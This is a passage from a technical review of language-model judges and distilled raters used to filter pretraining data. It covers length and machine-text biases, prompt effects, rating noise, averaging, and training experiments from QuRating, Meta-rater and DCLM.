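A judge may rely on length because longer texts often take more effort to write. Whether this is an error depends on the criterion, since a longer text has room for more facts but is not better written because of its length. Wettig and colleagues found that telling the judge to ignore irrelevant features did not fully work. They also compared excerpts with the same number of tokens, which removes the length cue.

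Newer judges may need less protection against length bias. In a test on 50 questions with chatbot answers, *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) found that well-prompted models did not consistently favour longer answers. However, padding is a crude way to lengthen an answer, and the result may not hold for long web pages with real content.

Small raters can learn a length bias from their training data even when no judge labels that data. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary web pages from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers that they treated as high-quality text. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than most web pages, and the classifier learned to score short pages higher. Changing the mix of lengths among the good examples did not remove the bias, which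 disappeared only when the team chose ordinary pages similar in length to the good examples. A classifier trained with different good examples did not show the bias, so a developer has to check each rater separately.

Another problem is that many raters receive only part of a long document. The three raters in Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment all use an embedding model that accepts 512 tokens, so a page's score may depend entirely on its first few hundred words.

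*Which Long Documents Matter?* (2026) measured how truncation affects a different kind of score, based on perplexity, which developers can use to choose documents for teaching a model to handle long inputs. The team scored each 128,000-token document on its first eighth, quarter, half or full text, and trained a model on each resulting selection. On a benchmark of long-document tasks, the models' results at the longest inputs were 46.1, 47.2, 49.9 and 50.0, respectively. Scoring the first half therefore worked about as well as scoring the full text, while scoring only an eighth lowered the result by 3.9 points. Scoring the second half instead of the first gave similar results.

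QuRating and Edu-QuRating rate short pieces of a document and average the ratings. This covers the whole text but cannot assess how the pieces fit together, such as whether a course introduces ideas in a sensible order. Idahl and colleagues' propella-1 models accept up to 64,000 tokens, which is enough to read most documents whole. None of these projects compares the two approaches on the same documents.

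### A preference for machine-written text

If judges favour text written by language models, filters will select more of it as it spreads on the web. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, tested for this preference with descriptions of 109 products and abstracts of 100 scientific papers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote new versions. The judges, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mixtral-8x22B, Llama-3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B, then recommended one of two products to a client or chose one of two papers for a literature review. The team showed each pair in both orders and kept the abstracts to roughly equal lengths. The table gives the share of choices that went to the machine-written version.

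| Machine-written text | Five judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions by GPT-3.5 | 62–79% | 29% |
| Product descriptions by GPT-4 | 83–95% | 28% |
| Abstracts by GPT-3.5 | 52–67% | 46% |
| Abstracts by GPT-4 | 70–82% | 60% |

The people were research assistants, who could also answer that they had no preference. That option lowers their figures slightly, but it cannot explain the gap on product descriptions. The result for abstracts is less clear, because people also preferred GPT-4's versions, so some of the models' preference may reflect better writing.

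Judges may give machine-written text higher scores because it is easy for a language model to predict. Wataoka and colleagues had earlier found that judges gave higher scores to predictable text, whoever had written it. QuRating's style ratings also tended to be higher for predictable text, which fits this explanation.

The models also seem to share the preference for machine-written text. In a later version of the experiment, five models wrote the texts, which now included film summaries, and judged one another's work. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 of these choices to see whether each judge especially favoured text from its own model. It found an extra preference of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), after allowing for how much all judges liked each writer's text and how much each judge liked machine-written text in general. By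 comparison, the judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did.

Judges of whole papers may have a similar preference. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that model reviewers favoured machine-written research papers and suggested that the papers' vocabulary might be responsible. The share of distinct words in these papers was 0.43, nearly twice that in human papers. But the machine-written papers were shorter, and shorter texts repeat fewer words, so length may explain part of the difference.

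Whether a model favors machine-rewritten text seems to depend heavily on the criterion it is given. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) had a model judge how relevant documents were to search queries, using 4,000 query-document pairs in their original and machine-rewritten forms. The rewritten documents did not get higher scores. Relevance depends mostly on a document's topic, which rewriting doesn't change, whereas presentation can have more influence on the choice of a product or paper.

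For pretraining data, this suggests that the preference would affect ratings of writing style most. It is also hardest to call an error there, because some machine-edited text is more polished. Ratings for facts and trivia or required expertise should stay the same when a rewrite preserves the content, so a rise would be easier to identify as an error. None of these experiments used QuRating's prompts for those criteria.

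The closest thing to a tested remedy was tried on chatbot answers. Żatuchin cites a study in which rewriting both answers in the same style reduced judges' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. Rewriting every web page before rating it would take far more compute than the rating itself, but a developer could rewrite only the sample that the judge rates.

### Prompt wording and bunched scores

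A judge may interpret a vague criterion differently from one document to the next. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that, in preliminary tests, asking a model about overall quality could produce inconsistent ratings. For its corpus of Portuguese web pages, the paper instead used narrower criteria, including educational value and content on science and mathematics. It does not give figures for the improvement.

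More detailed instructions also help general-purpose models. When Idahl and colleagues gave some of these models the short propella-1 prompt instead of the full instructions, the models' agreement with Gemini 3 Pro's labels consistently fell. Part of this drop may have occurred only because the models lacked information about the conventions behind those labels, but a developer who has chosen those conventions needs the judge to follow them.

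The evidence conflicts on whether the prompt should describe a helpful assistant or an expert. QuRating's comparisons were better with the helpful assistant. *DataMan* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for scores from GPT-4-Turbo, which were more varied when the prompt described an expert in rating text. But the expert prompt also included advice not to hesitate to use the full scale, including extreme scores. Either change could explain the improvement, though the advice seems the more likely cause.

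Even with that advice, scores can bunch near the top. DataMan gives 48 of its 56 scores for the four best-written texts in QuRating's set of ten as 4 or 5. These texts deserve high scores, but DataMan gives the same overall score to Fitzgerald's novel, the Wikipedia article and the news report. As with the judges in Licht's study, a score calculated from the model's probabilities might separate them without changing the prompt.

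Peng and colleagues argue that scores can also reveal differences that comparisons miss. They ranked 58,824 documents by QuRating's ratings and looked at the ten in the middle, which had nearly identical ratings but overall DataMan scores ranging from 3 to 5. But the two systems rate different qualities, and documents with similar writing style can reasonably differ in overall quality, so the result doesn't show that either method missed a difference it should have found.

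### Inconsistency between repeated runs

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different ratings. Peng and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to 0. That makes the ratings more repeatable but not more accurate, since a judge for which a 3 and a 4 are about equally probable will give the same one each time.

Overall results can be much steadier than individual verdicts. Laurito's later experiment covered 75 combinations of judge, writer and kind of text, and Żatuchin found repeated runs for 29 of them. The share of cases in which the judge chose machine-written text typically differed by only 1.2 percentage points between runs of the same combination. Each share summarises hundreds of choices, so verdicts that changed in opposite directions would cancel out.

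The largest difference was 16 points, when GPT-3.5 judged film summaries by GPT-4. The share was 54% in one run, 66% in another and 70% in the published one. Invalid answers rose across the same runs, from 22 to 94 to 142 out of 500. The shares leave them out, so each run covered a somewhat different set of choices. A developer who discards unreadable ratings could have the same problem, especially if the judge fails more often on certain kinds of page, such as code or tables. Counting the failures for each kind of page would show whether this happens.

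### Errors added by distillation

Distilled raters disagree with their judges on a substantial minority of documents. *Fanar* (2025), which presents an Arabic model, trained a rater on scores from the FineWeb-Edu prompt. The rater matched the judge's score about 70% of the time, which the paper describes as comparable to FineWeb-Edu's English rater. DataMan's rater matched nearly 80% of its judge's scores, and Edu-QuRating's matched about 90% of its judge's comparisons, but comparisons are an easier test because guessing would get half of them right.

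The direction of the errors matters as well as their number. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) trained a classifier to label individual lines of web pages, and it more often let poor lines through than rejected good ones. Its developers preferred this because they did not want to discard useful text. Fanar's developers used their rater only to remove pages with scores of 0 or 1, so confusing a 3 with a 4 did not affect which pages were removed. Using the same rater to select only the best pages would have been much riskier.

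More ratings from the judge help only up to a point. Garrod and colleagues trained the smaller of their raters on between 20,000 and 400,000 comparisons and measured the loss between its predictions and the judge's probabilities. The loss fell from 0.307 with 20,000 comparisons to 0.245 with 200,000, but only to 0.244 with 400,000. Some of the remaining loss comes from the judge's own uncertainty, so even a perfect rater could not eliminate it. A larger base model raised accuracy on all six criteria.

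Errors from the two stages can add up. Suppose that a judge picks the better text in 90% of pairs, and a rater reproduces 92% of the judge's choices. If their errors are independent, the rater is right when both stages are right or both are wrong:

0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.836

The real result could be better if distillation smooths out some of the judge's random mistakes, as it probably did for Ali's raters. But a rater can learn a consistent mistake as easily as the criterion. If the judge always gives pages about schools an extra point for educational value, the rater will learn to do the same.

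### What averaging can and cannot remove

Averaging repeated answers from one judge reduces only the errors that vary from run to run. If a judge's ratings of a page are too high by *b* on average and vary randomly with a standard deviation of *σ*, then the average of *n* independent ratings has

mean squared error = *b*² + *σ*² / *n*

Suppose that *b* is 0.4 and *σ* is 0.5. The typical error, the square root of this quantity, is then 0.64 points for one rating and 0.41 for the average of 25. More ratings would barely help, because the error cannot fall below 0.4. Swapping the order of two texts reverses position bias, but asking again does not reverse a bias towards a tone or a topic.

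Averaging over several models can also reduce a bias that only one of them has, such as a tendency to give unusually high scores, but it does little about biases they share. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's three raters scored the rewritten pages 0.30, 0.43 and 0.41 points higher, so their average would still rise by 0.38. Those raters use the same embedding model, which may make them more alike than most. But the judges in Laurito's experiment came from different companies and still all strongly preferred machine-written text, and models' errors are correlated on other tasks too.

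Reducing an error that all the judges share requires information from outside the panel. Human ratings of both versions of a rewritten page would show how much of the change in the judges' scores is justified. Where the rewrite should not affect the score, a developer could give both versions the same score in the rater's training data. Liu's results suggest that this kind of training can work, but no one in these studies has tried it on a rater for pretraining documents.

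## What training on the highly rated documents shows

Developers rate documents to train better models, so the most direct test of a rating is to train one model on highly rated text and another on randomly chosen text, then compare them on benchmarks. This tests whether the ratings are useful, not whether they are reliable or valid. A judge could rate required expertise perfectly without helping to choose data for a small model, which may learn little from advanced papers. Conversely, if a judge gives neatly formatted pages high scores for writing regardless of their prose, it could still select excellent training data if those pages happen to be informative.

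Suppose that a rating is connected to a document's usefulness only through the quality it is meant to measure. If the relationships are linear, then

correlation(rating, usefulness) = correlation(rating, quality) × correlation(quality, usefulness)

A training run measures only the product of two correlations, one between the ratings and the property being rated, and one between that property and usefulness for training. A poor result for style ratings may therefore mean that the judge misjudged style or that style matters little for training. For example, if style ratings correlate at 0.9 with actual style, but style correlates at only 0.1 with usefulness, the product is 0.09. A much cruder rating of educational value, with correlations of 0.5 and 0.6, would reach 0.30.

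*MiniCPM4* (2025), which presents a family of small models, calls this kind of test expensive and indirect, but the models' developers still used it. They gathered candidate examples for a quality filter, including texts that a language model had scored above 4, and kept only those that improved a model in a cheaper trial run.

### Sampling by rating

For QuRating, Wettig and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens each, chosen from their rated corpus of 260 billion. Each run took 200 H100 hours. They drew the documents at random, with probabilities that rose with the rating *s*:

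*p* ∝ *e*<sup>*s*/*τ*</sup>

The temperature *τ* controls how strongly the ratings affect the choice. As *τ* approaches 0, the rule selects only the top documents, and as *τ* grows, selection becomes closer to random. The team scaled the ratings to a standard deviation of 1 and got its best results with *τ* = 2. At that setting, a document rated 1 standard deviation above the average is *e*<sup>0.5</sup>, or 1.65, times as likely to be drawn first as an average one. A document rated 2 standard deviations above the average is 7.4 times as likely to be drawn first as a document rated 2 standard deviations below the average.

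The sampling mildly favors highly rated documents. If the ratings follow a normal curve, the sampled documents have an average rating just under 0.5, while the top 11.5% of documents (30 billion of 260 billion tokens) average about 1.7.

The team tested each model on ten tasks: five on reading comprehension, three on common sense and two on world knowledge. As a control, it also reversed the ratings, either favouring low-rated documents or taking only the lowest-rated ones. The table shows average scores on the ten tasks. Training on randomly selected documents gave an average of 44.9, or 46.8 with 50% more text.

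| Criterion | Highest-rated only | Sampling that favours high ratings | Sampling that favours low ratings | Lowest-rated only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educational value | 46.7 | 46.7 | 44.7 | 40.3 |
| Facts and trivia | 45.8 | 46.2 | 45.0 | 41.4 |
| Required expertise | 43.9 | 46.0 | 45.0 | 42.3 |
| Writing style | 43.4 | 45.0 | 45.1 | 41.9 |

Sampling by educational value improved performance on all ten tasks and nearly matched the model trained on 50% more text. It was also the only criterion with a clear advantage after the team trained the models to follow instructions. GPT-4 rated the educational-value model's answers better than the random-selection model's 57.3% of the time. Sampling by facts or by required expertise raised performance by more than a point. Sampling by writing style made almost no difference, even though GPT-3.5-turbo's judgments had matched the team's on 97.6% of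 the hand-picked pairs for that criterion.

Small differences in this table may be due to chance. In a separate experiment, Wettig and colleagues trained two models on the randomly selected text, ordering it from low to high expertise for one and from high to low for the other. The models scored 45.5 and 45.4, against 44.9 for a shuffled order. The team concludes that ordering by expertise helps, and the two orders did help on different tasks. But since opposite orders raised the average by about the same amount, the shuffled run may have scored half a point too low by chance. In that case, every gain over random selection is overstated by that much, although comparisons between criteria are unaffected.

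### Why the top documents can make a worse model

Models trained on only the top-rated documents for writing style or expertise performed worse than a model trained on randomly selected documents. Wettig and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. On ordinary text from the same corpus, the random-selection model had a perplexity of 8.96, where lower values mean better predictions. The models trained on the top documents reached 10.53 for style and 11.54 for expertise. Sampling that favored highly rated documents, but didn't take only the top ones, gave 8.90 for style and 8.93 for expertise.

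The expertise model shows what a narrow selection leaves out. It predicted scientific papers slightly better than the random-selection model did, but ordinary web pages much worse. The benchmarks follow the same pattern:

| Training text | School science questions (ARC-Easy) | Everyday physical problems (PIQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expertise | 60.4 | 57.8 |
| Random | 57.5 | 68.6 |
| Lowest expertise | 41.9 | 69.4 |

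Sampling documents low in facts or in required expertise also helped on all three common-sense tasks. Text that demands little expertise probably includes recipes, repair tips and other accounts of ordinary life, which a model needs for practical problems.

A lack of variety can't be the whole explanation, though. Models trained on the top documents for educational value and for facts also had high perplexities, 10.59 and 10.56, yet they beat random selection. The content of these documents may have been useful enough on these benchmarks to make up for the lack of variety.

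For every criterion, training on the lowest-rated documents gave the worst results, so even the style ratings contain some information about usefulness. Models trained on the documents rated highest for style scored 1.5 points above those trained on the lowest-rated ones, compared with gaps of 1.6 points for expertise and 6.4 for educational value. The style ratings may mainly identify text that is barely prose, such as tables and keyword lists, and differences among competent texts may matter little.

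Training results can also give indirect evidence that ratings are valid, when a benchmark tests what the ratings are meant to measure. On Natural Questions, where models must answer factual questions without a text to consult, the model trained on the documents rated highest for facts answered 5.7% correctly, compared with 4.1% for the model trained on randomly selected documents and 1.9% for the one trained on the lowest-rated documents. All three scores are low, but their order is what one would expect if the ratings reflect how many facts a text contains.

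### Learned weights for 25 scores

The QuRating runs tested one criterion at a time, apart from one that mixed the four selections. For Meta-rater, Zhuang and colleagues asked how much each score contributes when a developer combines many of them. They gave every document 25 scores. Eleven came from simple rules, such as the number of words, three measured similarity to books, Wikipedia and mathematical text, and eleven came from trained raters, including QuRating's four. They then learned a weight for each score:

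1. They drew 25 random weights, added up each document's weighted scores and selected the documents with the highest totals.
2. They trained a tiny model, with 18 million parameters, on the selection and measured its loss, or prediction error, on separate text.
3. They repeated this with new random weights. The benefit levelled off after 256 models.
4. They fitted a regression model that predicts the loss from the weights, used it to search a much larger number of combinations, and averaged the most promising ones.

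If all 25 scores had counted equally, each would have had a weight of 4%.

| Score | Weight | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Educational value (QuRating) | 5.64% | 1 |
| Educational value (FineWeb-Edu) | 4.93% | 2 (tied) |
| Facts and trivia (QuRating) | 4.77% | 5 |
| Professionalism | 4.05% | 18 |
| Readability | 3.93% | 20 |
| Required expertise (QuRating) | 3.73% | 21 |
| Writing style (QuRating) | 0.05% | 25 |

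The ranks exaggerate the differences in weight. Required expertise ranks 21st, but its weight is close to an equal share. The combination also includes professionalism, a refined version of the same criterion, and together the two have 7.8% of the weight. Only writing style, cleanliness and average word length have weights far below 4%.

Zhuang and colleagues interpret the weights as the scores' real influence on performance and note that style's low weight fits QuRating's result. But a low weight can also mean that a score is redundant. If two raters scored every document identically, only the sum of their weights would affect the selection, and the regression could assign that whole sum to either one. Style overlaps with several other scores in the set, such as readability and fluency. The raters' correlations with most other scores were below 0.6, which the team takes as a sign that they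 capture distinct qualities. But a score can be largely redundant even if its correlation with each other score is moderate. If ten other scores each correlated at 0.5 with style and at 0.3 with one another, they would together account for about two thirds of the variation in style scores.

QuRating's perplexities support this explanation, because style alone did as well as any other single criterion, and the Meta-rater weights were also chosen to reduce prediction error. But a plain average of all 25 scores gave a benchmark result of 44.65, against 47.01 with the learned weights. Since most of the learned weights are close to equal, part of this gain may come from almost ignoring style, cleanliness and word length. The scores also have very different distributions, so their weights are hard to compare unless the scores are first put on a common scale.

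The team also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on data selected with each QuRating criterion alone and tested it on eight tasks, five of which QuRating had also used. The table shows the gains over random selection in percentage points.

| Criterion | Wettig and colleagues, ten tasks | Zhuang and colleagues, eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Educational value | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Facts and trivia | 1.3 | 2.3 |
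| Required expertise | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Writing style | 0.1 | 2.1 |

Style rose from last place to third, and its gain was larger than the 1.9 points from doubling the amount of random text. The style score was therefore useful by itself, although Meta-rater gave it almost no weight, which also suggests that it overlaps with the other scores.

The choice of tasks does not fully explain why the two teams' results for style differ so much. On the three science tasks that both teams used, the style models averaged about 57% in each study, but the random-selection model averaged 57.6% in Wettig's study and 52.8% in Zhuang's. The difference on those tasks therefore comes mostly from the baseline. It is unclear which baseline is more typical because the teams trained their models differently, with Zhuang's team using one tenth of the learning rate that Wettig's used.

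### Human agreement and training results in DCLM

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the project behind the DCLM classifier, tested whether filters that agree more with human judgement produce better models. Sixteen volunteers, all AI graduate students or professors, labelled 499 random web pages as good or bad for training a language model. The pages had already passed simple rules for removing junk, and each received three labels.

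The instructions were to consider the benchmarks the model would be tested on, whether a page would help with open-ended tasks such as writing a letter or a poem, and whether it was harmful. The examples of good pages were a noodle recipe and a bland article on the pros and cons of travel guides. The bad examples were a schedule for a telephone prayer line and an advertisement for a radio show.

On average, two of the three people gave a page the same label 71% of the time, and all three agreed on 281 pages. If people use the two labels in the same proportions, they would agree at least 50% of the time by chance, so kappa is at most about 0.42. This is low for labels used as a reference, but the majority label of three people is more dependable than one person's label.

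The team then compared several filters with the majority labels and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 28.8 billion tokens from each filter's selection. CORE is the average score on 22 tasks, rescaled so that 0 matches guessing and 100 is a perfect score.

| Filter | ROC-AUC with the human labels | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge (Mistral-7B) | about 82% | about 28.5 |
| Best word-based classifiers | about 73% | above 31 |

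The word-based classifiers use fastText, which is based only on the words and pairs of adjacent words in a page. Their ratings agreed less with people's, but the data selected with them was better for training. The classifiers that produced the best and worst training data in this group had about the same agreement with people, so comparing them with human labels could not have shown which was better. Agreement with people had a weak positive relationship with results on one question-answering task, a weak negative relationship with results on another, and no relationship with results on most tasks.

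Li and colleagues conclude that human intuition may not reliably identify the most useful documents, and suggest that people may choose too narrow a range. The experiment is strong evidence that agreement with human labels is a poor substitute for a training run, but weaker evidence against human selection, because nobody trained a model on documents chosen by people. ROC-AUC also covers the whole ranking, while each filter kept only about the top 15% of pages, so a filter with a mediocre ROC-AUC could still choose its top pages well.

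The judge agreed closely with people partly because both received similar instructions and examples. The judge had to assess whether a text was well structured, informative and free of harm, and whether it taught tasks such as writing "letters, poems, emails". It seems to have followed these instructions fairly well, so the problem may be how they define a useful page. Filtering with the judge still helped a little, since unfiltered text gave a lower CORE score of 27.5.

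These results show that a model's ratings can agree fairly well with people's ratings and still be a poor way to choose data. They don't test QuRating's criteria directly, because both the people and the judge rated general suitability for training.

### What quality classifiers select

The DCLM classifier was trained on 200,000 good examples and 200,000 random web pages, and the choice of good examples strongly affected the results. 7-billion-parameter models had a CORE score of 41.0 when the good examples were a mix of instructions and Reddit explanations, and 35.7 when they were Wikipedia text. Wikipedia is better edited than Reddit, so the higher score evidently didn't come from more polished examples.

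Nait Saada and colleagues studied why such classifiers work. An ideal classifier gives a document the score

*s* = *p*<sub>good</sub> / (*p*<sub>good</sub> + *p*<sub>web</sub>)

where the two terms are the document's probability in the good set and in the web at large. Suppose that one document has probabilities of 4 and 2 in a billion, and another has 1 and 0.1. The first is four times as common in the good set, but it scores only 0.67 while the second scores 0.91. The classifier therefore prefers documents that are unusual for the web, even if they are not typical of the good set.

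In experiments with 350-million-parameter models, stricter selection generally improved results on ARC-Easy. But with most sets of good examples, very strict selection made the models worse at predicting those examples, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtering works mainly by removing bad text, and much less by selecting text that resembles good text. They recommend using it to discard poor documents at scale instead of picking out a tiny "golden" subset.

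They also proposed a stricter test of quality. If clean data is better in general, a model trained on it should predict even dirty data better than a model trained on the dirty data does. This prediction mostly held when they made text dirty by shuffling the words in some documents, but not for the classifier's selections. The classifier's scores therefore probably reflect similarity in style or subject matter, which happens to suit the benchmarks.

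These classifiers learned from example texts rather than a judge's ratings, so the result may not apply to QuRating. QuRating's samples narrowly pass the same test. On ordinary text from the corpus, sampling by any of the four criteria gave a perplexity of 8.90 to 8.93, against 8.96 for random selection. But sampling documents with low expertise also slightly beat random selection, at 8.95, so the differences are too small to prove much.

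### Benchmarks, repetition, model size and the judge

The benchmark averages in these studies cover only questions with short or fixed answers and tasks in which the model chooses the best continuation of a text. None of these tasks tests how well a model writes, so the averages could easily fail to show a benefit from training on beautiful prose. They are much better suited to showing a benefit from training on educational documents, since many of the tasks resemble school tests.

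Required expertise is especially hard to evaluate with small models. Of QuRating's ten tasks, MMLU seems the most likely to show a benefit from training on advanced text, because its exam questions include university and professional subjects. But all of QuRating's models scored between 23% and 28% on its four-choice questions, about what guessing would achieve, so any benefit on those subjects could not be detected at that model size.

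Training settings can also hide a benefit. In a DCLM experiment with 7-billion-parameter models, filtering raised the MMLU score from 25.4 to 29.2 with one learning rate and from 25.5 to 38.3 with a higher one. Small runs are a better guide to broader averages. Across ten ways of selecting data, CORE results for 1.4-billion-parameter models correlated at 0.96 with those for 7-billion-parameter models. Large differences are therefore unlikely to reverse completely in the larger models, but the correlation is not enough to settle differences as small as those between QuRating's criteria.

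Strict selection can also force a developer to repeat text. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* trained one-billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens of filtered text. It generally showed a model each token at most twice, but keeping only the top 10% of Arabic text meant copying that text ten times. A poor result in such a case could come from the repetition rather than the ratings. In DCLM, which started from a far larger pool, keeping the top 10% worked better than keeping the top 20%, with CORE scores of 41.0 and 38.7.

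Selecting documents by their ratings can still help larger models. With all 25 scores combined, Meta-rater beat random selection by 1.7 points for a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, and by 3.1 points for a 7.2-billion-parameter model trained on 150 billion. But these runs did not test the criteria separately, so they do not show whether selecting for style, facts or expertise alone would help a larger model.

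Ratings from a language model are not always the best choice at that size, either. When the DCLM team trained 7-billion-parameter models on 280 billion tokens, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a CORE score of 41.9, and the one trained on DCLM's own data set had a score of 48.9. The two data sets also differ in how their developers extracted and deduplicated the text, so the filters may account for only part of the gap.

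A stronger judge might improve the results, since QuRating used GPT-3.5-turbo and the prompted judge in DCLM had only 7 billion parameters. Meta-rater trained its professionalism rater on ratings from Llama-3.3-70B, a more capable model, using a prompt that described each level in more detail. In its comparison, selecting documents by professionalism gave an average score of 45.26, while selecting by QuRating's required expertise gave 45.29. The better judge and prompt brought no visible gain, though the raters also differ in size and in whether they were trained on scores or comparisons. Difficult text may be of limited benefit to a small model, in which case even perfect ratings of required expertise would not raise the score much.
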